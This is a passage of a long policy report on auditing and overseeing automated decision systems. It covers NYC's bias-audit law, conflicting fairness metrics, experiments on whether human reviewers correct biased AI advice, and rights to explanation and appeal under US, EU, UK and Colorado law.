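Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest group's share.

Scoring above the median may not get an applicant an interview, because few employers with a long list of applicants interview half of them. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview.

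Filippi, Zannone and colleagues made this criticism in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began. An earlier draft of the city's rule had compared the groups' average scores. They argued that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and might gain from a more demanding test, but that interest doesn't affect the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues, who include researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union, reached the same view. They recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range, with attention to the cut-offs that employers use.

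### Why fairness measures conflict

A better cut-off would still leave open which kind of equality the auditor should look for. Amsterdam's developers found that they could not close every gap at once, and a short piece of algebra explains why. It involves four quantities, each calculated separately for every group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group's applicants who would do the job well.
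- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those good applicants whom the tool passes.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people passed who are in fact good.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool passes.

They are tied together by an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

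A hypothetical tool screens two groups of 2,000 applicants each, with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.7 for both. In the first group *p* is 0.5, so 1,000 applicants are suitable and the tool passes 700 of them. Those 700 are 80% of everyone it passes, so it passes 875 people in all, including 175 of the 1,000 unsuitable applicants, a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second group *p* is 0.3, so 600 applicants are suitable and the tool passes 420 of them. It passes 525 people in all, including 105 of the 1,400 unsuitable applicants, a false positive rate of 7.5%.

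A suitable applicant has the same chance of passing in either group, and a recruiter can trust a pass equally for both. Yet an unsuitable applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to pass. The selection rates are 43.75% and 26.25%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. The developer could raise the ratio by lowering the second group's cut-off, but then the TPR and PPV would no longer match. Unless the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, somebody has to choose which of these measures is most important to equalize.

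That doesn't excuse every low ratio. Base rates may differ because of how the employer defines a good employee, as with the applicants marked down for lateness because they depend on unreliable buses. Employers also rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so in practice nobody can calculate the TPR or FPR from hiring records alone. The impact ratio needs only a list of who applied and who got through, which is a good reason for a law to start with it. An employer that finds a low ratio should then have to justify the tool or change it, but Local Law 144 doesn't require either.

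### What an auditor can see

An auditor who receives only a table of outcomes can calculate impact ratios but cannot explain them. An auditor who can also submit applications to the tool can change one detail at a time and see whether the score changes. With the code, the model's internal parameters and the training data, an auditor can find out what the developer trained the tool to predict, check for proxies such as postcodes, and test the components separately. An auditor can learn how much weight recruiters give the score only from the employer.

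Local Law 144 sets no minimum level of access for auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that it also doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually inspect the developer's systems. Auditors told researchers that they struggled to get even the data they needed. As one compromise, Gerchick and colleagues suggest that the company run any test the auditor requests through a remote connection, without handing over its proprietary model.

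Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for Local Law 144 that also examines who in the company is responsible for addressing bias and how the company assesses risks. These checks don't affect the ratios, but they can show whether anyone is likely to act on a bad one.

Outsiders can test general-purpose language models for bias without the developer's cooperation. They can use a method that economists have long used on human employers, sending the same application under different names and comparing the answers. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, the bias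 could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also found that models favoured women, but the models it tested preferred Black candidates to white ones. The bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. It changed interview rates by up to 12%. A year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan had tested a different kind of language model, which matches résumés to job descriptions, and found a strong preference for white-sounding and male names.

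These results can all be right, because the researchers used different models, tasks and instructions, and a small change in any of them can evidently reverse a bias. A company therefore can't rely on a general finding that language models favour or disfavour some group. It has to test its own tool with its own instructions, and test it again when the developer changes the model. An annual audit is too infrequent for that. The models in all three studies are already old, and an employer in New York could go through several versions between audits. The experiments also measured only the model's score. A recruiter may correct that score or, as experiments on human review have found, simply follow it.

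### Few audits, and a flattering selection

Wright and colleagues report that in late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the documents that the law requires employers to post. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and job pages. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

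The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may have sent its notices by email, or may have hidden the document where a student could not find it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which is some evidence that the law can change behaviour, though not necessarily in the way its drafters intended. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. They conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

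Few audits have been published. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained the 116 audits they analysed, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted a report. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law would not cover all such software. The audit is supposed to be annual, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

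Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what each team counted. The Cornell team counted individual impact ratios, and only 9 of 386 were below 0.8. The team behind the larger study counted audits, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone.

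Both samples probably look better than the market as a whole. Auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools they saw violated the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers publish mainly good results, the public record can't show how biased hiring tools are.

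### The comptroller's test of the enforcer

In a December 2025 report, the state comptroller examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its system "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting.

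All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the department's review could not find any that had posted nothing.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints, and it received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCI sells these audits and conducted the HireVue ones described above. Even a working hotline might not have helped much, because the City of New York's guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice has no way of knowing.

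The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Neither point is unreasonable, but an agency that does not look for violations will find little evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that it may do so, and nothing in the law's text requires a complaint before enforcement.

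Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since appointed Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, to run the department. By April, Gibson Dunn was warning companies in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The firm advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

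Law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients that enforcement is coming, and most of this activity concerns prices and subscriptions, not hiring. A clearer sign of change would be regulators deciding to look for employers that use a covered tool and have posted nothing.

### What it costs to ignore the law

An employer that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The table uses fines of $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each day after that, and an illustrative cost of $20,000 a year for an audit and the related paperwork.

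| Days fined | Total fine | Expected penalty if the chance of detection is 1% | Chance of detection above which complying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $5 | None: the fine is always below the cost |
| 30 | $44,000 | $440 | 45% |
| 365 | $546,500 | $5,465 | 3.7% |

If the city fined employers for every day of a violation, a modest chance of detection would be enough to deter them, but the chance appears to have been tiny. DCWP found at most one in 17 of the potential problems that the comptroller's staff found in the companies it reviewed. If it reviewed one company in 20, which is a generous assumption, and noticed one violation in 17, the chance of detection would be about 0.3% and the expected penalty for a year-long violation would be about $1,600.

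Publishing an audit also carries legal risk, which further weakens the incentive to comply. A ratio below 0.8 helps anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* has sued a developer of hiring software. Federal agencies have offered no protection to employers that publish in good faith. Employers with good results pay only for the audit. Those with bad results, whose audits the public most needs to see, have the strongest reason not to publish, because their legal liability could far exceed the city's fine.

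Better detection would help more than higher fines. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcer before they use a tool, and that the enforcer publish all the audits in one place. Inspectors could then compare the register with what developers say about their customers. An employer could still claim that its tool falls outside the law, so the law's definition of a covered tool would have to depend less on the employer's account of how it weighs the tool's scores.

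Other states have not copied the audit. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires written notices rather than audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. In Illinois, since 1 January 2026, an employer violates the state's civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whether or not it has commissioned an audit. The state still has to settle how employers must notify workers, and it postponed those rules in June 2026.

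## Does human review catch an AI system's mistakes?

A bias audit tests the tool, but in many workplaces a person still reviews the tool's score before deciding on an applicant. Lawmakers rely heavily on this kind of review. Canada's directive, for example, reserves the highest-impact decisions for humans. Michigan could have avoided most of its false fraud findings if somebody had read the files. But a reviewer who approves whatever the computer proposes catches no mistakes. Researchers have studied how reviewers respond to a machine's advice, both in experiments and in real offices.

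### Why so many rules require a person

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a review of the legal and technical literature, identifies three reasons for human oversight. A person may notice an error or a bias. A person can also be held responsible for a decision, which software can't be. And a person can respond to individual circumstances. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings can extend a deadline. Only the first reason depends on the reviewer being good at finding mistakes, but it is the one lawmakers invoke when they treat review as a safeguard. Human oversight is also politically convenient, because it lets a legislature permit a system without deciding how accurate it must be.

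Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

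Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, which can lead to two kinds of error. A recruiter may reject a good applicant because the software gave a low score, even though the CV in front of her contradicts it. She may also miss a forged diploma because the software raised no alert.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that Article 14, which names it, will achieve much. The article requires developers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but motivation and workplace organisation also cause it, and deployers control those. Another article tells deployers to choose competent reviewers, but Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must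 catch. A breach would also be hard to prove, because a regulator would often need to know the right decision before it could show that a reviewer had relied too much on the machine.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise systems governments should not be using. Suppose a city wants to buy a fraud model of doubtful accuracy. Critics object, and the city replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. This reply removes much of the objection's force without improving the model. If the model later flags innocent people for fraud, the city and the seller can both blame the caseworker. Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at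 all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both for public approval.

Green's second flaw depends on the first. If reviewers do catch most mistakes, the reassurance that they give the public is deserved.

### Two experiments with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him because it suggested inattention. Each remaining selection therefore had to include two candidates from one group and one from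 the other.

Each participant chose first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations, one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Some participants shifted towards the recommendations even though they called them poor or unimportant.

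One possible remedy is to have people take a test of their unconscious racial associations before they choose candidates. Participants who did so chose candidates who defied the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

These participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody gained or lost a job. The equal qualifications are a more important limitation, because a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie made no visible mistake in that choice. The discrimination appears only across many choices. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers pass on an AI's bias, but it doesn't show that they would accept an unqualified applicant if the AI recommended one, because it never did.

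*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a similar test that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or repaid generously.

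About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when an AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is useful. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

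Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no preference by sex, though their bias by nationality remained, and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Reviewers can reject nearly half of a system's advice and still pass on its bias if the advice they accept consistently favours the same group.

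This setting was artificial too, since participants saw only six facts about each applicant and had only a few euros at stake. But the researchers also interviewed 13 participants about their real jobs, and their answers suggest that review might be harder in an office. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

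### A trial with real children

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection agency in Colorado. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers review the latest reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They can investigate only about 30% of them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran there from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the team worked as usual. The teams didn't have to consult or follow the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

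Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, with about 13 admissions per 100 children instead of 17. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). It was significant on an index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the way they would combine them.

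The equity results are weaker. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more of these hospital visits than other children. The estimated gaps shrank by 50% to 80% when teams had the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to a software error. They also found that teams with the score investigated far fewer Black children whose estimated risk was low. They describe this fall as significant, but the whole sample included only about 170 Black children, and the size of the effect varies with the method of analysis. Investigations of Black children overall fell by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

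The trial compared social workers who had a score with social workers who did not. It shows that a score can help them, but not that they correct its mistakes. For legal reasons, the trial had no group of children whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the families with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

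Teams that had the score did not investigate more high-scoring children, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. But the children they decided not to investigate turned out to be safer than those whom teams without the score had passed over. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings, and what was new in a family's situation more often. The score had apparently summarised the family's history, which let the teams focus more on the latest report.

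### Why the results differ

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the staff would see on each of 19,545 applications. Showing the more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission. The staff evidently weren't deferring to the scores, but the experiment can't show whether their decisions were right.

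*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at an AI's list of candidates before searching the database themselves. The AI's lists were the least fair to women and men, the recruiters' own lists were fairer, and lists from recruiters who used both methods were the fairest. But recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the vacancies where they did may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which would probably help with or without AI.

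| Study | What reviewers knew that the system did not | Who decided | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington résumé experiment | Nothing | One person | None | Reviewers copied the bias |
| European Commission experiment | Nothing | One person | A few euros | Reviewers mostly ignored the advice but still absorbed its bias |
| Colorado trial | The latest report about the child | A team of about five | Real | Children had fewer harmful hospital visits |
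| University admissions experiment | Essays, recommendation letters and context | Admissions staff | Real | Different scores barely changed decisions |
| Danish job portal | The results of their own searches | One recruiter per vacancy | Real | Using both gave the fairest lists |

The explanation that best fits the pattern is that reviewers improve decisions when they have information the system lacks. The Colorado algorithm used a family's past but not the new allegation. A child with no record would get a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate by law. A child with a long record would get a high score even if the new report described nothing that legally counts as abuse. A social worker could correct both errors because she had heard the report. The Commission's researchers, by contrast, deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same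 facts, so a professional who disagreed with the AI had little basis for doing so except his own preferences. Extra information therefore probably determines whether reviewers' disagreement improves the decision, though it may not determine how often they disagree. No study in the table varied the information at random, so this is an inference from comparing very different settings.

Time also matters, though the evidence is less clear. The Washington participants had about a minute for each serious candidate. In Colorado, the benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, and Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists. But hard cases take longer and also leave more room for improvement, so the extra minutes may not have caused the benefit. The admissions staff did not defer to the score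 even as applications piled up, so time pressure evidently doesn't always make people defer, though it gives them less chance to find what a system has missed.

Group discussion could explain some of Colorado's success, since a colleague may question a number that someone working alone would accept. Larger teams there reduced some disparities more than smaller ones, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random, and the effect on children's health did not clearly differ between them. A group is not essential, since the Danish recruiters also improved on the AI while working alone.

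Reviewers in all five studies were free to disagree with the system, so that freedom can't explain the contrast. The Washington participants could have rejected every recommendation without consequences for themselves. Reviewers still need that freedom, because without the power to overrule the system they aren't reviewing it. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarised by Lee and colleagues, comes closer than any of the five to testing whether people catch errors. It found that child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

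Real stakes may make people more careful, which could explain the better results in the three studies where decisions had real consequences, but they don't ensure fairness. Lee and colleagues also describe a reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. The judges' decisions sent people to jail, yet they departed from the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the gap between the two groups.

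Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means that people can't usefully work with an algorithm. It is much stronger when applied to the kind of review that many rules permit, in which one person looks at the same data the machine used, has little time and never learns whether the decision was right. His second claim follows for that kind of review.

### What a rule would have to measure

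To ensure that reviewers do more than sign off on the system's output, a rule would have to specify the conditions of review. Reviewers would need relevant information that the system lacks, such as an interview with the claimant or the original documents. The deployer would have to limit each reviewer's caseload and could not penalise staff for overriding the system in good faith. It would also have to tell reviewers how their past decisions turned out, because the professionals in the Commission's study said they rarely found out.

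Good conditions don't guarantee good review, so the rule would also need a measure of reviewers' performance. The share of recommendations they override is a poor measure because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50, a rate of 5%. One overrides exactly the 50 that are wrong. The other picks cases at random, so she corrects two or three errors and overturns about 47 sound recommendations.

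An agency could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding made-up cases to their queue. In some, the system's recommendation would contain a known error, such as an income counted twice, and in others it would be sound. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The sound cases would show how often she overrides the system needlessly. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate and require any agency that fell below it to improve the review or stop relying on it. Such tests would become more important as the systems improve, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

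Planted errors can test reviewers only where somebody knows the right answer. No single choice in the Washington experiment was wrong, and admissions staff can reasonably disagree about an applicant. For decisions like these, the deployer could hide the tool's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado trial did, and compare each group's results with and without it. If reviewers treat women and men alike without the recommendation but not with it, they are passing on the tool's bias.

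The main objection is the staff time required. Fifty planted cases a quarter, at ten minutes each, would take each reviewer about eight hours. An agency with 200 reviewers would lose the equivalent of roughly three full-time staff, and would also need people to write convincing cases and keep them out of the real records. A small employer that hires twice a year could not gather enough cases for a meaningful result.

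Proper review takes far more staff time than the test. Fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 claims comes to 2,500 hours, which could use up most of what the agency hoped to save by automating, and claimants would wait longer for their money. An agency could reasonably decide that this is too expensive and carefully review only the decisions that could do the most harm. It should not then cite human review as a safeguard for the rest, and the system would need to be accurate enough to make those decisions without review.

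## What are people owed when an automated system decides about them?

A company's reviewer may miss an error that the affected person would spot at once, because that person knows where she works and which bills she has paid. Four protections let her use that knowledge: notice that a system is involved, an explanation of the result, correction of wrong data, and an appeal to a human.

### One refusal, four protections

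Suppose a hospital cleaner in Denver applies online for a personal loan. The lender's software starts everyone at 700 points, deducts 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and 30 for less than a year with the current employer, and refuses anyone below 650. Her file shows two missed payments and seven months with her current employer, so she scores 590. But one of the missed payments belongs to a stranger with a similar name. She has also cleaned the same wards for six years, and her employer changed only because a contractor took over the hospital's cleaning and kept the staff.

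She learns from the notice that there is something to ask about, but notice is the easiest of the four protections to make useless. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, a lender must announce beforehand that it uses an automated system, but a prominent public posting or a link near the application form is enough, and she may scroll past it. She gets no notice at all if the lender decides that the law doesn't cover its software. Most of the New York employers that answered researchers' letters had reached that conclusion about their own software.

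An explanation lets a person who is refused credit check the lender's reasons against her own circumstances. Americans have had a right to one since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. It is not sufficient for the lender to say that she fell short of its "internal standards" or failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the rule's official commentary lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how it counted against her.

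Here are four ways to explain the same refusal:

| What the lender sends | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our internal lending standards." | Nothing |
| "Credit history; length of employment." | Order her credit file and guess which entries mattered |
| "You scored 590 and needed 650. Missed payments in March and June cost you 80 points. Starting with your employer seven months ago cost you 30." | Recognise that the June payment isn't hers, see that removing it would bring her only to 630, and look for evidence about her job |
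| The complete formula of a model with 400 inputs | Nothing, unless she can hire a statistician |

The right to correction covers the stranger's missed payment. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute the entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify. Removing the missed payment raises her score to 630, but she is still refused. Her employer's name and start date are accurate, so she can't have them corrected. Colorado's new law also excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction.

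Only an appeal can solve the remaining problem, because somebody has to read her old payslips and see that her new job is the same as her old one. That would restore 30 points and bring her to 660. Federal credit law gives her no right to such a review. Colorado law will, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under that law, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output.

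The details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general is still writing. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of a shopper whom a store refuses a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and may then stop without looking at other evidence. A reviewer who treated the cleaner's appeal this way would confirm that 630 is less than 650 and close the case, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's definition of review. Under another part of the draft, the reviewer should consider new evidence if the system lacked important information, so her loan might depend on how well she words her request. The experiments on human review suggest that people add most when they know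 something the software doesn't.

### How much of the decision must software make?

Most of these laws protect her only if software played a large enough part in the refusal, and they differ widely on how large that part must be.

| Law | Part that software must play | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | None; it covers every refusal | In force |
| EU, Article 22 | It decides alone, or produces a score on which the decision-maker "draws strongly" | In force; amendments proposed |
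| United Kingdom, 2025 act | It decides without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | It substantially replaces human decision-making | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Its output affects the result and is more than a minimal factor | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

A high threshold for what counts as an automated decision gives companies an incentive to add token human review. A lender can have an employee approve whatever the software proposes, and the applicant may then lose her right to a reviewer who would actually read her payslips.

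### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let them have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

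European data protection authorities have said that token human review doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant refused by a bank can't see whether the employee considered her file for ten minutes or just clicked a button, and the bank has little reason to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. If the court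 had accepted that argument, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it.

The court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less certain whether the ruling covers a bank that scores applicants itself and has an employee approve the result.

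On 27 February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of which of her personal data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The third explanation in the table above does this for the cleaner.

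These rights may now change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would describe automated decisions as allowed under set conditions, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. This matters because under a prohibition the company must show that an exception applies. Another group, Liberties, warns that a separate change to Article 12 would make it harder for people to get their own data, which they need before they can correct it.

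A draft compromise among national governments left out the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, was still working on a second compromise text in April 2026. There is no sign that the EU has adopted any version since, so the original Article 22 appears to remain the law.

The United Kingdom inherited the same article but has replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may generally make significant decisions by software alone. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data or ethnicity. In return, companies must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act defines a solely automated decision as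 one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes token human approval harder to defend. A refused borrower has much the same rights as before. The main difference is that the lender no longer has to justify automating the decision.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's regulations require businesses to describe an automated decision system to customers when or before they collect the data. The description must include what the system produces, what role a person plays, and how the business would decide if the customer opted out. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that businesses must then, with some exceptions, either let customers opt out or offer an appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the result. On request, a business must also disclose the output and how the system processed the customer's information to reach it.

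However, the rules apply only if the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. This is a sensible test of review, but each company decides for itself whether it passes. The rules exempt small companies. They also exempt much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so living in Los Angeles might not help the cleaner much.

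### Colorado's change of course

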